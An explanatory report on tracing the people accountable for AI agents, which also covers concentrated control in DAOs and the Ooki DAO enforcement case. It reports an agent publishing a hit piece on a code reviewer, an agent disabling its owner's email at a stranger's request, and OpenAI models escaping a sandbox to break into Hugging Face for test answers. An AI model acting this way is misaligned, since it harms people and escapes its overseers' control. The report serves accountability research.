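# Finding the people accountable for AI agents that appear to act on their own

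## What has to be established to name the person behind an agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools such as a browser, an email account, a programming environment or a payment service. A person or organisation starts the agent, but people who deal with it often cannot tell who did. Finding out, which researchers call attribution, means linking an observed action to an agent, the agent to an account, and the account to a person or organisation accountable for the action.

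Suppose an account called "northgate_77" sends a woman two hundred insulting messages over a weekend, publishes her employer's name, and answers each of her replies within seconds at any hour of the night. She suspects that no human is typing. She has the username, the messages and the times they arrived. She wants the messages to stop and the posts to come down, and she may want compensation.

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who reviews code for the plotting library matplotlib, rejected a change that an AI agent had submitted under the name MJ Rathbun. The agent then published an article attacking his character. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh described the agent's ownership as unknown and wrote that, in theory, whoever deployed such an agent is responsible for what it does. In a follow-up on The Shamblog, he added that even if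 a human had prompted the attack, nobody could trace that person.

### The parties who may stand behind an agent

Seven kinds of party can contribute to a single act, though one company often fills several of the roles.

The model developer trains the AI model. The vendor hosts it, receives the agent's requests and logs them against a customer account. OpenAI and Anthropic do both for their own models. Where a developer has published a model's files for anyone to use, the vendor may be a different firm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenRouter and Fireworks AI as examples. Knowing the developer narrows the search very little, because nearly all of the 30 prominent agents documented in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) relied on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini.

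The developer of the agent software writes the program that repeatedly calls the model, carries out what it returns and feeds the results back. MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a free program of this kind. Its developer may have no contact with its users. Shambaugh pointed out that such software was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and that no central actor could shut the agents down.

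The operator sets up the agent, runs it and holds its accounts. In EU law this role is often called the "deployer", and some researchers call it the "owner". The user gives the agent instructions but doesn't necessarily control it, as when a customer types a request to a shop's support agent. A hosting company may rent out the machine the agent runs on, and a funder may pay for all of this.

Blame for an agent's action can quickly spread across these roles, as a two-week experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) showed. Twenty researchers tried to provoke OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, chat channels and the power to run commands on their own virtual machines. One agent disabled its owner's email at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. The paper lists five candidates for blame without choosing among them: the person who made the request,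 the agent itself, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted access to the machine, and the model provider whose training left it open to such pressure. Participants in a workshop summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) wanted builders, integrators, platforms and end-users to share responsibility.

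That may be right as a matter of justice, but it gives the woman in the example nowhere to start. Her best first target is the operator, who can switch the agent off and knows what instructions it had.

### Four questions that people often confuse

1. Which agent acted?
2. Which account ran it?
3. Which person or company holds that account?
4. What must that person or company answer for?

It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the next. A username does not establish which agent acted, because one agent can maintain many usernames that appear independent, and a human can pose as an agent. The username is also not the account that ran the agent. "northgate_77" is an account on a messaging platform, but the relevant account for tracing may be the one used to pay a vendor for model calls.

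Linking an agent to an account still leaves the person to be identified, a step the research literature sometimes overlooks. The abstract of *Who Owns This Agent?* describes the goal of attribution as linking an interaction to the responsible account, but the paper's formal definition requires identifying the operator. Finding the account identifies the operator only if the vendor knows who its customer is. In an appeal for information on The Shamblog, Shambaugh asked anyone who claimed to run MJ Rathbun to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This is a sound test of who controls an account, but it doesn't reveal the person's name, and Shambaugh said the claimant could stay anonymous.

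Even a verified name can be the wrong one. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes attribution as two links, from the action to the agent and from the agent to a legal principal, which a legal proceeding then joins. It warns that the principal may be a straw man, a real and identifiable legal person who lent their name to someone else. It also argues that only attribution gives accountability legal force, because closely monitoring an anonymous agent does not produce a defendant, a bad reputation does not compensate anyone, and no preventive control catches everything. This seems correct for compensation but is too strong for stopping the harm, since a vendor can suspend an account without learning who is behind it. How far an investigator must go through the four questions therefore depends on what the injured person wants.

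For each act of an agent, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) divides the question of what someone must answer for into several: which legal person the agent acted for, whether that person had the authority and legal capacity to do it, and what rights and obligations follow. Philosophers have divided the question differently. *AUDITA* (2026) credits Matthias with the observation that learning systems open a gap between a harm and anyone accountable for it, and notes that later work split this "responsibility gap" into four: culpability (who deserves blame), moral accountability (who owes the affected people an explanation), public accountability (who answers to public institutions) and active responsibility (who has a duty to prevent the harm). A good trace can supply evidence about blame and identify someone for a regulator to summon, but it cannot by itself settle who had a duty to prevent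 the harm.

### Autonomy does not remove the operator

Whether an agent acted autonomously is a separate question from who is accountable for the act. An agent can do something nobody ordered and still have an operator who started it, chose its tools and left it unattended.

The clearest example is from July 2026, when an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it. OpenAI had been testing how well they could exploit software flaws, with some of their safeguards deliberately off, in what it described as a highly isolated environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied software packages to that environment, used it to reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that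 an employee ordered the attack. But OpenAI chose the test, reduced the models' tendency to refuse, and ran the machines, and it did not use the models' initiative to argue that responsibility lay elsewhere.

The agent's degree of autonomy in the matplotlib case remains in dispute. The operator eventually wrote to Shambaugh, who published the statement on The Shamblog. The operator claimed to have told the agent in general terms to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and to have answered its reports with short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the article without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI all along. The person behind the agent would be much more to blame in some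 of these cases than in others, but there is a person to find in all three.

*Operational Agency* (2026), an article on tracing culpability in AI systems, argues that an agent's autonomy can shield the people around it because established legal doctrines depend on what a person intended or could foresee. It therefore proposes reading the system's operations as evidence of the human choices that shaped them. A commentary on the matplotlib case from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, suggests that where no human chose the words, it may be better to place accountability at the level of system design, which would shift attention from the operator to whoever built the system. Both proposals concern what people must answer for once an investigator has found them, and neither is a reason to stop searching.

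Some agents may also be less autonomous than they appear. Shapira and colleagues reported that most of the seemingly autonomous acts in their experiment involved a human who noticed a failure, restarted a job or told the agent to check its email. Their agents ran on early, unreliable versions of OpenClaw in February 2026, so such human involvement may well be less common today.

### Why no single party can complete the trace

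Chocron and colleagues point out that agents use the same networks and accounts as people and leave many of the same traces, so they are not inherently more anonymous. They are hard to trace because different parties hold different pieces of the record.

| Party | What it can observe | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Victim, or the platform where the act took place | The act itself, usernames, network traffic, times | The vendor, the session and the customer account behind the agent |
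| Vendor | Text going into and out of the model, times, sessions, customer account | What the agent did with the output, and on what machine |
| Hosting company | The rented machine, its connections, the customer who pays for it | The vendor's account records, and often the meaning of what the machine does |
| Operator | Instructions, settings and accounts | Often any reason to come forward |

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much evidence a victim can gather without learning who was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, from which the company reconstructed the attacker's movements in hours. It still did not know which model had powered the attack. OpenAI's security team had meanwhile noticed anomalous activity on its own side, but the companies connected their evidence only after they made contact. The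 public learned the answer five days after the first disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An individual with a screenshot is in a much weaker position than these two large technical organisations, which had staff working on the problem.

An operator can also deliberately scatter the record or destroy it. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator later deleted the virtual machine and the server. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reported that this left the agent's internal structure unrecoverable. If an agent runs on a home computer, there is no hosting company to ask, and if its model runs there too, there is no vendor's log either.

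Victims may not know to look for an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 agents in their index do not, by default, disclose to users or third parties that they are AI. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's workshop observed that current logging practices are based on the assumption that an identifiable human is behind each online action.

Despite these difficulties, Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already solve individual incidents by combining platform records, server logs, payment trails and legal orders. They worry about volume, because each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations, and agents can produce incidents faster than people can investigate them. They propose planting a distinctive marker, or canary, in content that the agent will read and then having the vendor search its logs for the marker.

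### An earlier case of organisations with nobody in charge

Before AI agents were common, people claimed that nobody was in charge of a type of organisation called a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. Its members run it through programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. Pahari (2026) explains in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* that one of these programs, the governance contract, sets out how members take part in decisions and how much influence each of them has.

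Influence in a DAO usually comes from governance tokens, which are tradable assets that carry votes. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025) gives the example of MakerDAO, a lending organisation in which members' voting power depended on how many MKR tokens they held. Token holders may vote to create or destroy tokens, or to sell assets from the treasury and share out the proceeds. Many holders have no time to vote, so DAOs let them assign their votes to a delegate.

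People may control a DAO through control keys as well as votes. These keys are secret credentials that let their holders move funds, change code or shut the system down, without a vote if the DAO's programs permit it. Identifying who runs a DAO therefore requires finding who has effective control, meaning the practical power to stop, change, fund or redirect it, regardless of the roles set out in its documents.

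Decentralisation is a founding principle of DAOs, but Pahari reports that their governance is often highly centralised in practice. In *Systematizing DAO Governance*, Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) found that the largest delegate controlled a median of 42% of the voting power across 52 DAOs. *Governance Risks in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2026) treats token holders, delegates and developers as people who may all exercise effective control, but cautions that concentration is a vulnerability and not in itself evidence of manipulation. Similarly, evidence that someone controls an agent is not in itself evidence that they misused that control.

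The precedent also shows that people who control a system can benefit when it appears to have no controller. According to *Crypto-asset Taxonomy for Investors and Regulators* (2026), the issuer's duties under EU crypto-asset rules are far more likely to apply when a single legal entity controls the token. If control is dispersed, regulators tend to turn to service providers instead. An operator could benefit similarly by saying that an agent acted entirely on its own.

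The comparison has limits. DAO votes and payments often appear on a public ledger, where outsiders can count them, while an agent's model calls sit in a vendor's private logs. Dozens of people may also share control of a DAO, while an agent may have only one person behind it. But a blockchain address doesn't identify a person any more than "northgate_77" does, so investigators of DAOs have also had to link accounts to people.

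### When a method counts as having worked

Some methods for finding the person behind an agent have much stronger evidence than others, so this report sorts them into three grades. A method *worked in a real case* if it identified someone who admitted responsibility or whom a court or regulator held responsible. It *worked in a test* if researchers have measured its success only in experiments. Otherwise it is *proposed*, even if engineers have already built the system. The person identified may be a company, since a company can explain what the agent did, stop it, repair the damage and pay compensation.

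By this standard, the credit for identifying OpenAI in the Hugging Face case goes to OpenAI itself, which examined its own systems and chose to publish the result. Hugging Face's analysis of 17,000 events helped repair the damage but did not identify OpenAI. Canaries have worked in a test. The national identity system that He and colleagues describe for agents in China counts as proposed on the evidence of their paper, which predates the public launch and reports no measurements from use.

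No one can be given a grade in the matplotlib case, because the operator came forward and explained the set-up in some detail but stayed anonymous. Shambaugh had found a few clues to the operator's location and background but chose not to publish them.

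## What studies of DAOs found about who really controls them

Researchers have shown that a handful of blockchain addresses hold most of the votes in most DAOs they have examined. They have had much less success finding out whose addresses these are.

Born, Gati and colleagues tried to do both in *Who to regulate?*, a working paper that the European Central Bank published in March 2026 but that doesn't represent the bank's views. They studied four organisations in decentralised finance, or DeFi, in which programs on a blockchain provide financial services without a bank or broker. Aave and MakerDAO lend, Uniswap runs an exchange, and Ampleforth issues a token whose supply adjusts automatically to its price. They also wanted to include Curve and dYdX but could not get enough data on them.

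### A few addresses hold most of the tokens

Born and colleagues took each organisation's largest token holdings from Etherscan, a website that displays the public ledger of the Ethereum blockchain. They did this in the autumn of 2022 (the paper gives both October and November) and again in May 2023. These are the later figures:

| Organisation | Addresses holding tokens | Share of the top 5 | Share of the top 10 | Share of the top 100 |
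|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aave | 160,973 | 48% | 58% | 83% |
| Ampleforth | 26,271 | 59% | 67% | 93% |
| MakerDAO | 94,766 | 38% | 50% | 84% |
| Uniswap | 369,611 | 46% | 53% | 85% |

The 100 largest addresses held more than 80% of the tokens in all four organisations at both dates. None of the shares in the table had changed by more than five percentage points since the autumn, so a single large trade is unlikely to explain them.

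To find out who held the tokens, the researchers read the public labels that Etherscan attaches to some addresses, then searched the web and social media for the owners of others. Where several addresses had the same owner, they added the holdings together. For example, nine addresses labelled as Binance's together held about 10% of Aave's tokens. Binance is a large crypto exchange, which trades and stores tokens for its customers.

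In October 2022, addresses associated with the organisations held up to 43% of the tokens (at Uniswap), and exchanges held up to 22% (at Aave). By contrast, these two groups together held less than a quarter of Ampleforth's tokens, although its five largest addresses held 57%.

These labels only narrow down who the owners might be. An address associated with Uniswap could belong to its founders, developers or treasury, and Born and colleagues could not tell which. This matters because founders can vote as they please, while a treasury's tokens belong to the organisation as a whole.

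An earlier study, *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022), found similar concentration among delegates. Reaching a majority took eight delegates at Compound, a lending service; 11 at Uniswap; and 18 at ENS, which registers names for Ethereum addresses.

In *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues (2023) studied the insiders of 872 DAOs, meaning their owners, administrators and developers. In 178 of these DAOs, the DAO's own insiders had decided at least one proposal by themselves. In 66, insiders cast more than half the votes on average, counting people who were insiders at a different DAO. But in the median DAO, insiders cast only about 4% of the votes.

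How concentrated control is also seems to depend on what a DAO is for. Sharma, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared 100 DAOs in *Future of Algorithmic Organization* and found that control was less concentrated in those with a social or public purpose than in those for investment or infrastructure. Studies of financial DAOs may therefore overstate how concentrated control is in DAOs generally.

### Measuring how few delegates could decide a vote

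The combined share of the 100 largest holders is a crude measure because it can be 80% both when each holds 0.8% and when one holds 75% and the other 99 share 5%. Madhwal and colleagues use three finer measures, calculated from each delegate's share of all delegated votes. The largest share is s₁, the second largest is s₂, and so on.

The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

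It equals 1 when one delegate has every vote and is close to 0 when many delegates have equally small shares. Squaring makes a large share count for much more than several small ones with the same total.

The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of delegates who together hold half of the votes:

NC = the smallest k for which s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ ≥ 0.5

Fritsch and colleagues require more than half, which makes a difference only when the shares add up to exactly 50%.

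The effective quorum coalition is the smallest number of delegates who could meet the quorum, the minimum turnout that makes a vote valid. If w₁ is the number of votes that the largest delegate holds, w₂ the number that the second largest holds, and q the quorum, then:

EQC = the smallest k for which w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ ≥ q

"Coalition" here refers only to the sum. The delegates need not know each other or vote the same way.

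Suppose the five largest delegates of a DAO hold 42%, 18%, 12%, 9% and 7% of the votes, twelve others hold 1% each, and the quorum is 30%. The Herfindahl index is 0.42² + 0.18² + 0.12² + 0.09² + 0.07² + 12 × 0.01², or 0.237. The two largest delegates together hold 60%, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 2. The largest can meet the quorum alone, so the effective quorum coalition is 1.

Now suppose an investigator discovers that the delegates with 42% and 12% are the same person, who therefore has 54%.

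| Measure | All 17 delegates are different people | The 42% and 12% delegates are one person |
|---|---|---|
| Herfindahl index | 0.237 | 0.338 |
| Delegates needed for a majority | 2 | 1 |
| Delegates needed for the quorum | 1 | 1 |

Linking addresses to their owners can reveal that one person holds a majority of a DAO's tokens. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) gives an extreme case, in which someone holds 51% of the tokens but spreads them over so many addresses that the DAO appears decentralised. Identifying owners can also lower the measured concentration, because an address that looks like one powerful voter may belong to an exchange that stores tokens for thousands of customers.

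The example is close to a typical DAO in the data Madhwal and colleagues collected in October 2026 from Tally, a website that tracks DAO votes. The median share was 42% for the largest delegate, 89% for the five largest together and 98% for the ten largest. The median Herfindahl index was 0.25 and the median Nakamoto coefficient was 2.

The effective quorum coalition could be calculated for 38 DAOs. In 24 of these, or about two-thirds, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone. The proportion was almost the same among DAOs that had recently completed a vote (14 of 23), so abandoned DAOs do not explain the result. In another 11 DAOs, the quorum was higher than all the delegated votes combined, so no group of delegates could meet it. If these are included, one delegate could meet the quorum in 24 of 49 DAOs, or about half.

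Madhwal and colleagues used a narrow sample, however, keeping only 54 of the 7,864 organisations they found on Tally. They dropped most of the others for having no recorded proposal, but they also cut the number from 636 to 80 by requiring a token whose market price they could match to the DAO. They left out DAOs that vote only on outside websites such as Snapshot, where Kitzler and colleagues got their data.

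Top voters' share of power depends on whether it is measured against delegated votes, votes cast or tokens in circulation. In Born and colleagues' data, Uniswap's 18 top voters held 52% of the delegated votes but only 14% of the tokens in circulation. At Ampleforth, 20 top voters held 96% of the delegated votes and less than 5% of the tokens. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) measured votes cast, and found that the largest voter in each Uniswap ballot accounted for 46% of them on average. It also found that concentration at Uniswap had gradually declined but was still high. All of these voters could lose their dominance if enough other holders took part.

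### How a DAO's own rules concentrate votes

After examining 48 active DAOs with large treasuries, Pahari argues that the rules, as well as apathy, are to blame for concentrated voting power. Registration, staking and delegation all had sensible purposes, but each can concentrate votes among fewer people.

In 36 of the 48 DAOs, holders must register an address before they can vote with the tokens it holds. This helps a DAO keep its treasury's tokens out of votes. But holders had registered an average of only 21% of the outstanding tokens (those neither in the treasury nor locked up for staff and investors). If a DAO has 100 million outstanding tokens and holders register 21 million, someone with 11 million of those can outvote everyone else.

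Many of the unregistered tokens were on exchanges or in lending programs, and lending programs often have no function for registering tokens. In 14 DAOs, exchanges and lending programs held more tokens than were registered to vote. Still, people who leave their tokens on an exchange might not have voted anyway, so low registration may partly reflect apathy.

Fifteen of the DAOs use staking, which requires holders to lock up their tokens for a period to vote. This prevents an attacker from buying a large number of tokens, voting to empty the treasury and selling the tokens straight afterwards. Pahari found no such attack on any DAO that used staking. In some DAOs, though, holders must lock their tokens for up to four years to get the most votes and the largest share of the profits, which few people want to do.

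Companies and DAOs have therefore set themselves up as intermediaries. They lock tokens on a holder's behalf, give the holder a substitute token that can be sold at any time, pass on most of the profits, and keep the votes. Convex had 53% of the votes in Curve, so finding out who controls Curve requires finding out who controls Convex. Similarly, StakeDAO had 57% of the votes in Angle, and Aura had 65% in Balancer.

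The evidence that delegation concentrates voting power is weaker. Most DAOs let an address delegate its votes to only one other address, which favours well-known delegates. In about a fifth of the DAOs, the ten largest delegates' combined share was more than five percentage points higher than the ten largest direct voters', and at Gitcoin the gap was 19.5 points. But in about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation, it made almost no difference. Pahari found one DAO, 0x, where delegation reduced concentration. It was also the only one that let holders split their votes among several delegates.

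### Why a large share of the votes does not prove control

A large token holder may not be entitled to vote with the tokens, may never vote with them, or may be outvoted. Investigators should check all three possibilities before concluding that whoever controls the address with the most tokens also controls the DAO.

Exchanges are the most obvious difficulty. Born and colleagues could not separate the tokens an exchange owns from those it stores for customers. In 2022 Binance registered to vote at Uniswap, then withdrew after a public outcry and called the registration a mistake. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) states that exchanges have never used their votes in DAOs, though they could. But Kitzler and colleagues mention reports that large exchanges combined to vote with their customers' tokens on Steem, another blockchain platform, so exchanges may not always abstain.

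The law doesn't settle the matter either. Pahari notes that when the crypto firms Celsius and FTX went bankrupt, their customers were treated as unsecured creditors, people the firms owed money, which suggests that the tokens belonged to the firms. Some DAOs also have no registration step to stop an exchange from voting. Pahari's example is Lido, where Binance was the largest holder and, in Pahari's view, could guarantee the outcome of a vote.

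Treasuries raise a similar problem. In 28 of Pahari's 48 DAOs, the treasury held at least a tenth of the tokens issued. These tokens should not normally carry votes, but Pahari found that ENS had allowed some of its treasury's tokens to register. This may help explain why voting power at ENS appears to have become more concentrated. In 2022, Fritsch and colleagues found that ENS needed more delegates for a majority than Compound or Uniswap did. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reported that one ENS delegate controlled half of the delegated votes, while Uniswap needed 16 delegates to reach half and Compound needed 13. If treasury tokens explain the change, the most powerful "delegate" at ENS may be an arrangement for safeguarding the treasury rather than a person with a large following.

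The top voter in a DAO can be a program. Born and colleagues found that Aave's top voter in December 2022 was a smart contract, the Aave Ecosystem Reserve. A program cannot answer a regulator's questions, so an investigator would have to find out who decides how it votes.

Other large delegates leave their power unused. Fritsch and colleagues found that the second-largest delegate at Uniswap, with almost 12.8 million votes from a single address, had never voted. They define a delegate as having potential power over a proposal if switching sides would have changed the result, and exercised power if the result would have been different without the delegate's votes. Exercised power was far lower than potential power. One of Compound's largest delegates could have changed the result of five of the nine proposals they voted on, but Compound's large delegates as a group disagreed with the small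 ones on only 6 of 84 proposals.

That agreement may mean that large delegates respect everyone else's wishes. But small delegates may be following the large ones, or people may not bother to propose anything the large delegates would reject. In either case, the large delegates would have a great deal of influence that the voting record does not show.

A delegate who can meet the quorum alone can still lose the vote. In the worked example, the delegate with 42% loses if all the others, with 58%, vote the other way. If half of those votes go unused, the delegate wins by 42 to 29. Low turnout is normal. In the median DAO that Madhwal and colleagues studied, the votes cast on recent proposals amounted to only about 4% of the token supply.

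Control may also shift in the days before a vote. Kitzler and colleagues recalculated the results of 8,116 proposals using the tokens voters held on each of the preceding 100 days, assuming that everyone voted the same way. In 1,202 cases the winning option would have changed at least once, and the changes became more frequent as the vote approached. This suggests that some people buy tokens to swing a vote, but Kitzler and colleagues caution that they have only found a pattern.

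Finally, some people have control without many votes. Madhwal and colleagues describe guardians and security councils, small groups whose keys let them pause a system or cancel a decision that token holders have already approved. The power to propose also matters. At Uniswap, submitting a proposal requires delegated votes worth at least 1% of the total supply. In March 2023, when a bank failure threatened a currency token that MakerDAO relied on, MakerDAO's Risk Core Unit drafted emergency measures, and members approved and implemented them within 48 hours. A list of the largest token holders would not have led an investigator to that unit. Investigators therefore do better to ask separately who can propose, approve, carry out and block a decision, and the same questions are useful for AI agents.

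### Finding out whose votes they are

Born and colleagues went further than most researchers to trace the voters. They began with 68 top voters across the four organisations. Most were delegates, and the researchers usually had only a pseudonym or an Ethereum address for each voter. They entered these into a search engine and read the accounts' posts on the organisations' forums. They also looked for matching names on GitHub, where programmers share code, and on social networks, where they checked whose posts each account responded to. For addresses that only passed tokens along, they used labels from Crystal Intelligence, a blockchain analysis service, to follow the transfers to an ultimate owner.

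According to the paper, about a third of the top voters remained unidentified. The shares in its detailed results are higher, at 25 of 68 voters (37%) in the first period and 23 of 50 (46%) in the second. The number of unidentified voters fell and the sample shrank, so the increase in the percentage doesn't mean that voters were getting better at hiding.

These figures also overstate how successful the tracing was. Born and colleagues counted a voter as identified if they could place the voter in a category, even one like "individual", which does not tell a regulator whom to contact. In the first period they found 14 individuals, 13 blockchain companies, eight student blockchain societies, five venture capital or hedge funds, and three voters associated with the organisations themselves.

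The researchers identified the top voter most clearly at Uniswap, where it was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in both periods. By May 2023, 125 token holders had delegated votes to it. A regulator would know to ask the firm about those votes, though being the top voter does not show that it was responsible for any particular decision. The researchers could not identify MakerDAO's top voter because the addresses they had were incomplete.

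Tracing voters by hand has worked only partly in a test, and none of the voters had to admit or answer for anything as a result. It also depends on voters being careless or open, for example by using the same pseudonym on a forum and on GitHub, which makes them fairly easy to follow. An online search won't identify a voter who creates a new address and never posts anything.

Fritsch and colleagues tried a more automatic method. They assumed that when one address sends governance tokens to another, the same person or organisation probably controls both. After excluding exchanges, they linked such addresses into groups, and found several groups at Compound and Uniswap that may each have had one owner. The method can link addresses wrongly, because people also send tokens to each other, and they did not claim to be certain. They thought two of the groups might belong to a programme through which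 a16z lends its votes to outside delegates. If so, the addresses have one owner but several people decide how to vote, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a single voter.

A token holder and their delegate can also be the same person using two addresses. Fritsch and colleagues found that at Compound and Uniswap, more than 90% of delegated votes belonged to delegates who got at least half of their votes from one holder. They suspected that in many of these cases the holder and the delegate were the same. Most other researchers have not tried to resolve such questions. Madhwal and colleagues count delegate records and warn that these are not the same as people, and Kitzler and colleagues say they did not aim to reveal identities.

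DAOs could avoid the problem by checking identities at the start, but only two of the 48 that Pahari studied do so. Goldfinch lets anyone own its tokens but requires an identity check to vote, and holders had registered 0.43% of the tokens. Nexus Mutual requires the check before anyone can own tokens, and holders had registered 72% of them. Two cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that people will avoid an identity check if they can get most of what they want without it.

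Born and colleagues conclude that, with the public data currently available, regulators cannot rely on token holders, developers or exchanges as the parties to hold accountable. They suggest that regulators consider making voters disclose their affiliations. Their evidence is much stronger on whether control is concentrated than on who holds it. Concentration matters in itself because EU crypto rules exempt fully decentralised services. Authorities can demand documents from an exchange or question a suspected founder, which researchers working from public records cannot do. In the Ooki DAO case, a US regulator took action against both the founders and the DAO itself.

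## How courts and regulators reached the people behind DAOs

The regulator in the Ooki DAO case was the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and similar trading in the United States. It already knew two of the people behind the DAO, because they had run the same service as an ordinary company. Deciding who else counted as a member was harder, both in this case and in two private lawsuits.

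### From a company to a DAO

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded, owned and controlled a company called bZeroX. From June 2019, the company ran programs on the Ethereum blockchain that let customers use borrowed money to bet on the prices of crypto assets. According to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)*, issued in September 2022, only Bean and Kistner could use the company's control keys, and they used them several times to stop trading and withdrawals after apparent thefts.

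In the CFTC's view, US law required a business like this to register and to check its customers' identities. bZeroX did neither, and its website advertised the lack of identity checks as an advantage. In August 2021 the company transferred the keys to a new DAO, which later renamed itself Ooki DAO. Kistner told users on a public call that the founders could do nothing if regulators asked them to comply, "because we've given it all to the community".

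The CFTC found that the business carried on much as before, except that token holders now voted on changes. The day after the transfer, Bean and Kistner proposed a budget for marketing, development and legal costs, which the token holders approved the following month. Individuals authorised by the DAO had to implement the votes.

### Serving papers through a chat box

On 22 September 2022, the CFTC (2022) announced a $250,000 settlement with bZeroX and its founders, and a lawsuit against Ooki DAO. The founders neither admitted nor denied the CFTC's findings, but agreed to stop taking part in the DAO and to cooperate with the CFTC, including in its case against the DAO.

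The CFTC held Bean and Kistner responsible for the period before the transfer because they had controlled the company, and for the period after it because they were voting members of an unincorporated association. Such an association is a group that pursues a shared purpose without forming a company, and if it operates for profit, its members can be personally liable for its debts. The CFTC treated people as members once they had voted with their tokens.

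A court cannot normally proceed against a defendant who has not been given the legal papers. The CFTC could not find an address for Ooki DAO or anyone authorised to accept papers for it, so it submitted them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them in the DAO's online forum. The Block (2022) reported that Judge William Orrick accepted this method in October.

Four outside organisations asked Orrick to reconsider: the DeFi Education Fund, the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, and LeXpunK, a community of lawyers and software developers. They argued, among other things, that the CFTC should have served individual token holders. At a hearing in December, the CFTC revealed that Bean and Kistner held tokens, which Orrick had not known. Five days later, Orrick ordered the CFTC to serve them both (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California,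 *Order to Serve Individuals or Show Cause*, 2022).

The CFTC did so, and Orrick gave his full reasons in the *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022). He had little doubt that the DAO knew about the case, because people had discussed it on the forum and held an informal vote on how to respond, and the DAO's Twitter account had mentioned it. Serving the founders was an extra precaution. Their settlement had already barred them from voting on the DAO's decisions, so they could not have led its defence from within.

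The outside organisations also argued that Ooki DAO was a technology, and that suing it was like trying to hold the internet liable. Orrick rejected this because of the control keys. The CFTC could have sued bZeroX over its use of the keys, and the token holders had since taken them over and voted on how to use them, so he concluded that the CFTC could sue the token holders as a group. But he took these facts from the CFTC's complaint and did not test them at a trial.

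Orrick took a broader view of membership than the CFTC did. On the facts alleged, he thought people who held tokens but never voted were also part of the DAO, since nobody had suggested any reason to hold the tokens other than being able to vote. Each holder would not necessarily have to pay, however. He noted that no one had alleged that individual holders could control the DAO's treasury, and that it was unclear whether the CFTC could make them hand over money from it.

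### A judgment against a defendant that never appeared

Ooki DAO did not respond to the lawsuit. In June 2023, Orrick imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023). He also prohibited further violations and ordered the DAO's website removed, which he thought might be the only way to make the prohibition effective.

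The judgment is weaker as a precedent because no party argued the DAO's side. When a defendant doesn't appear, a court generally accepts the well-pleaded allegations about liability as true. Orrick did so, and declined to adopt the CFTC's proposed findings of fact. The outside organisations could dispute the law, but they could not give evidence on the DAO's behalf or settle for it. They had warned that the CFTC had designed the case to end uncontested. Orrick replied that if the DAO stayed away, it would be by choice. The law firm Proskauer expects later courts to cite the decision but says its influence is uncertain because the case was uncontested.

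Orrick also wrote that the founders had "admitted" to running the trading platform unlawfully, although their settlement states that they neither admitted nor denied it. They had agreed that the CFTC could treat its findings as true in its other cases without having to prove them, and no court had examined the evidence for those findings.

The CFTC was able to reach a settlement with Bean and Kistner because they had left a trail before the DAO existed. They had registered a company, given interviews and led calls that anyone could watch on YouTube. Both had also worked on or promoted the service from within the United States after the transfer, which helped the CFTC establish that the US court had jurisdiction. Founders who had been anonymous from the beginning would have been much harder to reach. The CFTC told the court that it could not identify individual token holders because of the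 DAO's anonymous structure, and the judgment did not name any as defendants.

### When investors become partners

Losses from a hack of the bZx service also led to a private lawsuit, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*. The plaintiffs accused the DAO and its token holders of negligence. Goodwin's *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible* (2023) lists the founders, Ooki DAO as the successor, and software developers among the defendants.

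In March 2023 a federal court in California let the plaintiffs proceed on the theory that the DAO was a general partnership. People can form a general partnership by running a business together for profit, even if they never meant to. Each partner may then be liable for all of the partnership's debts. According to Proskauer, the court's reasoning meant that anyone who held the DAO's tokens at the relevant time could be liable as a partner.

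This rule is harsh on small investors. Suppose a DAO's negligence costs its customers $1 million, and the only member they can identify owns $500 worth of tokens. If that member is a general partner, the customers could in principle demand the whole $1 million. The member could ask the other partners to contribute, but would first have to identify them.

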